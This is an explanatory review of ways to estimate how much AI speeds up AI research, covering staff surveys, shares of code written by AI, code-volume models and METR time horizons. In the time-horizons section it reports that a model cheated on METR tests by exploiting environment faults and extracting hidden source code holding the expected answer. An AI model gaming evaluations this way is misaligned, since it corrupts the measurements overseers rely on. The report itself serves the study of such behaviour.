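METR's own employees reported lower gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may know from METR's earlier research that people overestimate how much AI helps, and have corrected their answers accordingly. They may instead have overcorrected. Or AI may help them less, because they do different work or can't easily switch to the tasks on which it helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, the other groups' answers are probably too high.

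METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least 10x on two or more value questions. It looked at public work that two of them had done with AI and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described achievements that did not fit METR's sense of what agents can do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

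These cases show that extreme answers deserve little trust, but not that the medians are wrong. A median changes very little if seven of 349 people say 3x instead of 10x. METR thinks the true values could plausibly be as high as these medians, but that people might have given lower answers if they had thought about the questions for longer.

As another check, METR asked people how much money they would want to give up AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, which METR sees as broadly consistent with a large gain in value. But METR had to use Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents named more than their entire estimated pay. Employees also have little reason to include the tools' full value in their answers, because most of the extra value goes to the employer.

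### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has asked its staff similar questions several times and published some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model and its tests. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 people, far fewer than the August 2025 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, August 2025 | 132 | 1.5x |
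| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | median 2x, mean 2.52x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | about 130 | about 4x |

According to Anthropic, staff in the August 2025 survey reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. One question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* covered only tasks for which people were already using Claude, and asked them to rate its effect on the time they spent on each kind of task, from a significant decrease to a significant increase. The answers can show where Claude saves time, but not how much faster it makes a person's whole job.

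The figures for Opus 4.6 appear in a comment on the Redwood Research post about Mythos Preview, which quotes the system card. With only 16 respondents, one person can shift the mean. If one of them gave the highest answer, a gain of 700%, leaving that person out would lower the mean from 2.52x to about 2.2x. The commenter compared the 2.52x with the later 4x and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity. This comparison is unreliable because the surveys covered different numbers of people and the figures are different kinds of average.

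Anthropic's accounts of the 4x figure use different averages. The system card for Mythos Preview says that technical staff gave a wide range of answers and that "the geometric mean is on the order of 4×", compared with having no AI. Two months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported a median answer of about 4x from a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams.

The geometric mean of five answers is the fifth root of their product. For answers of 1x, 2x, 4x, 8x and 16x, it is 4x, the same as the median, while the ordinary mean is 6.2x. METR suggests that a geometric mean might suit surveys of self-reported uplift if people's errors are multiplicative, so that they are as likely to give double the true figure as half of it. Neither mean corrects the error if most people err in the same direction.

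### What the fourfold figure could mean

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt objects that Anthropic's system card did not give the wording of the survey question or the time staff spent on it. It was also unclear how far Anthropic believed the figure, since the company wrote only that it takes the figure seriously and finds it consistent with its experience of the model. Greenblatt considered this especially unsatisfactory because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so other people could not easily test it. The survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model accelerated AI research.

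Greenblatt's own guess is a serial labour acceleration of 1.55x across all the work of Anthropic's staff, up from about 1.3x with Claude Opus 4.5. When a commenter asked what he relied on, he mentioned conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of the model. He calls the estimate imprecise but believes that employees who have thought about the question in some detail would also put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

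Greenblatt would shorten his forecasts if the true serial labour acceleration were 4x. His median estimate for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years. His median for a later milestone, which he calls AI R&D parity, would fall from five years to about 2.5 years. He would shorten them almost entirely because a 4x acceleration would mean that AI systems were already much closer to these milestones than he had thought, and less because such systems would speed up further research.

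Staff could report 4x when the true acceleration is much lower for several reasons. METR guesses that people in Anthropic's surveys compare how long their present tasks take with and without AI, which measures uplift on new tasks rather than uplift in value. A commenter on the Redwood Research post added that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has made much faster, and not yet of the slower tasks that now hold them up. The same commenter argued that a company can speed up by less than most of its employees do, because some steps in their shared work stay slow. Greenblatt agreed with this but doubted it was the main reason for the gap.

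The errors METR has measured elsewhere are large enough to produce a gap of this size. Developers in its early-2025 trial overestimated their speedup factor by about half (they estimated 1.25x, but the measured factor was 0.84x). The same proportional error would reduce Anthropic's 4x to 2.7x. In METR's survey, the medians for value were 47% to 67% of the median for speed. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed rather than value, that would reduce the 2.7x to 1.3x to 1.8x. These corrections come from different people, and one of them from much older tools, so they don't confirm Greenblatt's 1.55x, but they make it plausible that people with an acceleration of 1.55x would report 4x.

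### Anthropic's later statements

Anthropic described the survey in more detail in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed the added detail in an edit to his post. *When AI builds itself* then explained more clearly that respondents had estimated how their output using Mythos Preview compared with their output using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless.

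This condition excludes some of the work that inflates uplift on new tasks. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's software. The engineer who supervised it estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists the project as work that would not have happened without Claude. Respondents who followed the wording would leave such projects out, but they could still count extra charts or tests added to an ordinary project because AI made them quick. They could also interpret "output" as either how much they produced or how much it was worth.

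The figure would be more remarkable if respondents had really thought of their old mix of tasks, since uplift on old tasks is usually the lowest of the three measures. By Amdahl's law, that uplift could not reach 4x if AI left more than a quarter of their old work as slow as before. This is another reason to suspect that many respondents were thinking of something else.

Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and possible biases, and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate the effect of AI. It still finds the overall claim plausible and says that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. The factor for the company as a whole could be much lower if the other staff gain less or if core work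 fills only part of the week.

The system card for Mythos Preview also contains evidence that first impressions of a model tend to be too favourable. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

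A separate survey of 18 employees for the same card asked whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around the model. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the next system card, a more extensive version of this survey found that most staff did not expect Mythos Preview to become a full replacement. A model can greatly speed up people's work without being able to replace any of them, so these answers don't contradict the 4x figure. But short polls should be read with caution, since discussing the question changed some people's answers about the previous model.

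In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic refers to internal measures that combine staff estimates with data on how much staff use AI and what they produce, but gives no new survey figure. Anthropic says it can't be fully open about these measures for competitive reasons. It interprets them as showing that AI meaningfully accelerates its work, mostly in carrying out engineering and less in research judgement, but falls well short of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. Because that pace depends on more than labour, this does not settle whether AI accelerates labour by closer to 1.55x or 4x.

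### How to make surveys more informative

A better survey would state exactly which quantity it asks for. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, using questions like its own. The months question would suit Anthropic's case well, because an engineer could not justify answering "four months" by listing quick new tasks. She would have to believe that she would need four months without AI, working on whatever was most useful, to match what she achieved last month. Greenblatt asks companies to publish the survey's wording and how long people spent answering, and to say if they consider a survey too casual to mean much.

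METR suggests surveying managers or people who study productivity, who are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI pays off and might be less biased than staff judging themselves. Greenblatt would instead most like to hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift in detail and are interested in forecasting AI, even if they are not a representative sample. He also wants the views of named leaders, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, and would prefer an outside organisation to run the survey in the same way at every AI company.

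METR's own staff, who gave low answers, know the definitions and typical errors unusually well, but they have also read the same research and may all have adjusted their answers to fit it. Other well-informed groups could have the same problem, so agreement on 1.5x among informed employees at several companies would be more convincing if they had answered before seeing one another's estimates or any published figure.

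The question about giving up AI tools would be more informative if respondents risked losing them. METR proposes taking away their access for a month with some probability, which would give them a reason to answer carefully. It would also ask how much the employer would need to be paid, since the employer receives most of the benefit, and ask the same questions about other useful tools. If people wanted as much money to give up their calendar as to give up AI, their answers would reveal little about AI's particular value.

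METR wants to repeat its survey with the same people. In March 2027 it could compare their forecast of 2.5x with the uplift they then report, and ask them again about March 2026 to see whether they still say 2x. If they gave a different figure for that month, their answers would depend on more than the tools they had at the time. Consistent answers could still be wrong, and checking them would require a study that both surveys people and measures their work. METR knows of only one that has done both, its own trial of early 2025.

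## What shares of work and volumes of code show

Companies publish figures from records of finished work, mainly the share of their code that AI writes and the amount of code each engineer produces. Unlike surveys, these figures don't require people to imagine their work without AI, but they measure lines and tasks rather than time or value. Turning them into a speedup factor takes further assumptions, which can affect the result more than the figures themselves.

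### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code.

The share depends on which code counts. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the other 20% includes code that nobody wrote by hand, such as files that ordinary programs generate. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and put the share at about 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90%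 of code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once.

### Why an 80% share is not a fivefold speedup

The share of code that AI writes does not by itself show how much more productive engineers are. If it did, engineers would be five times as productive when AI writes 80% of the code, because they write only a fifth of it themselves. Redwood's two estimates would then imply that Anthropic's engineers were either twice or ten times as productive at the same moment, depending on whether the scripts were counted.

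The reasoning assumes that AI's lines take none of the engineer's time and that the lines she still writes are no harder than average. Suppose AI now writes 80% of the same code for the researcher in the earlier example, who spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work. If the remaining fifth is of average difficulty, it takes her four hours. If she also spends six hours briefing the AI and checking its work, her coding takes ten hours instead of 20, a coding uplift of 2x. Her whole week's work takes 30 hours instead of 40, an uplift on old tasks of 1.33x. But AI may have taken over the easy lines. If the fifth she still writes used to take half of her coding time, her coding now takes 16 hours, including the six spent on briefing and checking, and the uplift on old tasks is only 1.11x.

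A share also doesn't measure total output. Two engineers might each have written 100 lines of code a day before using AI. If one still merges 100 lines, 80 of them written by AI, and the other now merges 800, 640 of them written by AI, the share is 80% for both, even though only the second engineer's output has risen, by a factor of eight.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* extended this kind of measure from code to all of the company's AI R&D. Its R&D Automation Index rates work on a scale by Epoch AI. Epoch AI had found the O*NET catalogue of occupations too broad for tracking the automation of AI research, so it drew up its own list of tasks. According to Envisioning, a technology research site, the list has more than 60 tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building,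 running, analysing and communicating.

The scale runs from AL0, where people do not use AI, to AL5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and worked at AL3 or above on more than 90%. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

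Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate them. Because the models read discussions after the fact, their ratings may miss how much a person planned or corrected. The ratings may also be too generous to work done by similar models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

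Even accurate ratings would not determine a speedup. Suppose the percentages were shares of the time that Anthropic's present work would take by hand. If people needed a tenth of that time where Claude leads, half where it collaborates, and all of it for the remaining tenth of the work, they would finish in 45% of the time, which is an uplift of 2.2x on new tasks. If they instead needed 30% of the time where Claude leads and 80% where it collaborates, the uplift would be 1.45x.

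The index's rapid rise is also hard to interpret, because a task counts in full once it crosses the threshold between two levels. On the more favourable of these assumptions, a company where AI collaborated on 90% of the work and led none of it would have an uplift of 1.8x. Raising the share AI leads from 0% to 26% would then make staff only about 23% faster.

### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

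The amount of code per person can be more informative than AI's share of the work, because it shows how output has changed. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer the serial researcher uplift from this eightfold increase. His note gives his own view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did.

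Kwa models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else. Let M be the amount of code she produces and O the amount of other work, both relative to their levels before AI, so that each of them used to be 1. Let s be the share of her time that she spent on coding before AI. With a Cobb-Douglas function, her uplift is

U = M^s × O^(1−s).

Kwa sets s at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. Under Cobb-Douglas, the researcher keeps dividing her time equally, so O stays at 1. With M = 8, her uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

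For other elasticities of substitution ε, the general formula is

U = (s × M^ρ + (1 − s) × O^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

Anthropic has published M but not O. To find O, Kwa assumes that the researcher divides her time in the way that produces the most value. If AI makes her coding β times as fast, Cunningham's formula for uplift in value gives

U = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)),

and her code output is

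M = β^ε / U^(ε−1).

With M fixed at 8, one can choose an elasticity and solve these two equations for the coding speedup and the uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Other work, relative to before AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 1.66x | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 1x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 0.34x | 2.91x |
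| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 0.1x | 3.07x |

### Why the elasticity hardly matters here

The earlier example started from a known fivefold coding speedup, and the uplift in value depended heavily on the elasticity. Here, the known quantity is the amount of code, which reflects both the speedup and how much time people choose to spend coding.

If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free many hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold increase. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to work with lower marginal value. Kwa therefore prefers code output to coding speedup as evidence. If we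 knew only that coding had become eight times as fast, the uplift could be anywhere from 2.2x at an elasticity of 0.5 to 4.5x at an elasticity of 2.

The close agreement in the table is partly a coincidence. Near an elasticity of one, raising ε by one changes the natural logarithm of the uplift by about

s(1 − s) × (−ln M + (ln M)²/2).

This is zero when M equals e², or about 7.39. At M = 8 it is only 0.02, a change of 2%. If Anthropic's code output had instead risen 20-fold, the uplift would be 3.4x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x at 2, so the inference will become less precise if code output keeps growing.

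The uplift depends much more on the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa holds at one half for simplicity. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift would be 1.87x if coding took 30% of their time and 4.29x if it took 70%. It exceeds 2x only if coding took more than a third of their time.

The eightfold increase also rules out perfect complements, an elasticity of zero, where every unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could spend her whole week on other work and do twice as much of it, so she would need only twice as much code. An elasticity of 0.3 would allow an eightfold increase, but only if AI made coding about 114 times as fast and researchers spent just 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. He thinks it reasonable to believe that the speedup is below 23x and that staff spend more than 17% of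 their time coding, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5.

### When new code is worth less than old code

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa relaxes the assumption with a model that divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, in which the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took half of coding time before AI, for example, an eightfold increase in lines implies that AI made low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. The value of the code then rises about sixfold rather than eightfold, for an uplift of 2.49x. For low-stakes shares between 30% and 90%, Kwa's estimates of uplift fall between 2.33x and 2.66x.

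These results are slightly inconsistent, because the researcher in this model would have chosen the division of time that Kwa assumes for her before AI only if the two kinds of code took equal time. Measuring both kinds of code relative to their old levels, as in the formulas above, changes the range to about 2.4x to 2.8x but doesn't change the conclusion.

AI may also write more lines for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed issues both with and without AI allowed, and they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa himself calls this estimate sketchy. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

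Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than about a factor of two. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the later growth should be real. But he notes that the problem could get worse if researchers produce so much code that they no longer have time to read it.

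Some of the code may work well and still contribute little to research. Staff at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. These are Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Kwa argues that their value has a lower limit, because someone who spends an hour on such code presumably expects that hour to be worth as much as an hour of ordinary work. If AI made the task 25 times as fast, the code is worth at least 1/25 (4%) as much as the same amount of ordinary code.

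Suppose half of the new lines are worth only a tenth as much as the old ones. The eightfold output is then worth 4.4 times the old output, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls from 2.83x to 2.1x. If the code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the output is worth only 2.4 times the old output and the uplift is 1.55x, which happens to match Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic's staff with Mythos Preview. Moderate corrections like these can therefore reconcile eight times as much code with a modest speedup.

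A further problem is that researchers may spend more time coding than is most productive, because it has become fun or because their organisation encourages it. Suppose a researcher codes 4.8 times as fast and spends 83% of her time on it, producing eight times as much code. An observer who assumed that she had divided her time well would infer an elasticity of 2 and an uplift of 2.91x. If the true elasticity is 1, she is neglecting her other work and her uplift is only 1.66x. Kwa expects this distortion to grow as AI gets better at coding, but thinks wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

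Kwa is less worried about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. This average could rise without anyone producing more if occasional contributors stopped, but he considers this unlikely. If sales staff had started to code, they would probably have lowered the average.

AI probably also helps with other parts of research, which would raise the uplift. If it made everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate.

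His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible, but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic produces closer to 2.5 times as much real code, which would make the Cobb-Douglas uplift about 1.6x. Rush is also more concerned than Kwa about which people the average covers.

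Anthropic could resolve part of this disagreement with internal data, for example by measuring how researchers divide their time, or by testing how many lines it could delete from human-written and AI-written code without changing what the code does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information than Kwa had, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders still can't make these corrections themselves.

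That assessment included a new self-reported figure, drawn from informal Slack polls and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In Kwa's Cobb-Douglas model, a true uplift of 12x from coding alone would require 144 times as much useful code. Either AI now also helps a lot with the rest of their work, or the staff were describing something other than the value of what they produce.

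### Pull requests at a company that set out to double them

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting larger units than lines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months, with the help of AI. The company did not limit its engineers' spending on commercial AI coding tools, so He, Agarwal and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

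The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted it. The study therefore compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

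Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month. With strict controls for anything that affected all developers in the same month, the gain was 1.5x, so changes unrelated to AI may explain part of the doubling. Developers also chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

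By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. If an 80% share implied a fivefold speedup, a 90% share would imply a tenfold one, but the number of pull requests per engineer had only doubled.

He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, even though the company had announced pull requests as its measure of success, which gave engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was similar for junior and senior developers, but it was concentrated in newer projects and barely present in the oldest code. This fits the slowdown that METR found on large, mature projects in early 2025.

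The extra work fell to reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Anthropic likewise reports that human review has become a new bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers did not undo or fix finished changes more often than before, which suggests that quality held up. But these counts include only the faults that people noticed, and people were reading less closely.

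### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and compared their activity. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

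The increase was much smaller at later stages. MIT Sloan reports that the developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions made available to users). That is a speedup factor of 1.3x for releases, compared with 2.8x for commits. Demirer and colleagues also examined four major app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in overall app use.

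The study also includes a case in which developers increased their lines of code about as much as Anthropic's engineers did. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that one generation of tools raised the number of lines by 741%, or 8.4x, but pull requests by only 65% and releases by only 20%. LeadDev attributes these increases to autonomous agents, while Quartz (2026) attributes the increases in lines and pull requests to conversational assistants.

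Counting releases may underestimate the benefit, because a team can put more improvements into each release without publishing more often. App usage is an even less direct measure, since people have limited time for apps however good they become. Anthropic's researchers also don't write code mainly to publish it, and a script that answers a research question can be valuable even if nobody runs it again.

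Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" hypothesis, in which the steps that still depend on people limit what AI can add. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, half of Kwa's lower limit. Kwa's elasticity is a slightly different quantity, because it concerns substitution between coding and a single researcher's other work. But if 0.25 were correct for research as well, his model would give an uplift of at most 2.5x, however fast coding became, and an eightfold increase in equally useful code would require AI to make coding about 270 times as fast. That speedup is so implausible that, if the elasticity were 0.25, much of Anthropic's new code would have to be longer or less valuable than the old. Kwa instead takes the increase as evidence that coding can replace other work more easily than an elasticity of 0.25 implies. Choosing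 between these explanations would require knowing how much of the new code is useful.

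## How time horizons relate to speed and headcount

Lines of code and pull requests measure how much people produce with AI, but not what the AI can do by itself. A time horizon measures the latter directly, in human hours, so it is easy to mistake for the number of hours saved or workers replaced. Converting a horizon into either figure requires other quantities.

### Task length and team size

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed an early scale of this kind as an alternative to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as all-or-nothing. It defines a t-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The time limit does not apply to the AI.

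A 1-minute AGI would beat experts who have one minute to look up facts or answer questions about a short text. A 1-hour AGI would win at writing short articles or diagnosing patients, a 1-day AGI at developing new apps, and a 1-month AGI at founding a company or writing an operating system. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always break longer projects into parts.

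For systems that surpass individual experts, Ngo adds a second parameter, the number of people. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. A (1 day, 100)-AGI would beat a hundred people working for one day, and a (100 days, 1)-AGI would beat one person working for a hundred days. Both comparisons involve 100 person-days of labour, but the hundred people do better on work they can divide, while the one person does better when each step depends on the last. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

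The n in this definition is the number of people the system can beat. Ngo deliberately sets aside how many copies of the system run and for how long. He expects that AI will usually either be unable to do a task or need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. This is his answer to the problem of systems that succeed only with enormous amounts of computing. It doesn't fully solve the problem for an employer, since a negligible share of the world's computing power can still cost more than an employee.

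A commenter objected that experts bring years of learning to a task that takes them a second. He had helped to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. After a month or two, he could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser. Ngo answered that the task is the month of research, which requires a 1-month AGI. The commenter also pointed out that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. He expected AI to summarise a 10,000-page book long before it could do a month of original lidar research. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be smaller than people would otherwise think.

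### How METR measures a horizon

METR's time horizon is narrower than t-AGI. It mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the AI has to meet a fixed standard rather than beat experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR uses an expert's estimate for some tasks because it has no reliable timings for them.

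The AI system then attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each AI. If p is the probability that it succeeds on a task that takes people time t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t,

where a reflects how capable the AI is and b how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI has even odds on 16-hour tasks, and b is 0.69, which means that its odds halve each time the length doubles. Its odds are then 4 to 1 on four-hour tasks, a success rate of 80%, and 1 to 4 on 64-hour tasks, a rate of 20%. Its 50% time horizon is 16 hours and its 80% time horizon is four hours.

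The curve averages over different tasks. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Recent values and the limits of the tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An earlier version of the paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the current version gives o3 around 110 minutes. A year later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally because METR's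 task suite has few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 could already do most of the suite.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The chart still ended with this model in October, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

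Cheating is one reason time horizons are hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. In September, METR (2026) directly assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic. The capability tests in that assessment used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

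The human times are also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, notes that METR's suite contains 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, and that recorded human times support only five of these estimates.

Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measured times are unreliable too. For 97 tasks, most of those longer than one minute in the original suite, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It recruited the participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, so slow work could earn them more. In a sample of recordings, people spent 25% to 75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit their answers.

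Other features of the method push the times down. METR paid bonuses for speed and counted only successful attempts, which leaves out people who failed after hours of work. If every time were too long by the same factor, horizons would still double at the same rate, but a horizon of 16 hours might really be four. Witkin suspects instead that people with the right expertise would cut the times for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones, in which case horizons have grown more slowly than METR's chart shows.

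### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples gets an agent with a 16-hour horizon, and her team has a list of repairs that would each take one of METR's contractors 16 hours. She spends one hour briefing the agent on each repair and two hours checking its work. The agent fails half the time, and she then does the repair herself.

If she doesn't know the code and needs 16 hours by hand, as the contractor does, a repair with the agent takes her 11 hours on average (three hours every time, plus 16 hours by hand half of the time). She saves five hours, not 16, and her speedup is 1.45x. If she knows the code well and works five times as fast as the contractor, the agent slows her down, because she needs 3.2 hours by hand and 4.6 on average with the agent. For a 16x speedup, the agent would have to cut her average time on a 16-hour repair to one hour,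 including briefing, checking and failures.

She does better if she can predict which repairs the agent will fail at. If she gives it only the repairs it can do and immediately starts the others by hand, the unfamiliar repairs take her 9.5 hours on average, a speedup of 1.68x.

An agent's running time also differs from its time horizon. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If the agent takes two hours over each repair, one copy can attempt four in an eight-hour day and succeed on two. Those two repairs would take a contractor 32 hours, so the copy does as much in a day as four contractors. A hundred copies would do the work of 400. But people would have to brief the agents and check 400 attempted repairs a day, and at three hours per attempt, this would occupy 150 people. The headcount depends on the number of copies, the supply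 of suitable repairs and the number of people available to supervise them.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of running the agent. If each attempt costs $1,000 and half of them fail, each successful repair costs $2,000 on average, more than the $1,600 an engineer would charge for 16 hours at $100 an hour.

Work that people can divide into independent pieces doesn't count as one long task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An AI with a one-hour horizon could replace many people on such work if enough copies ran at once. Translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineer-years, but Claude's translation doesn't show that it has a three-year horizon, because copies of Claude worked on separate files and Sumner supervised them.

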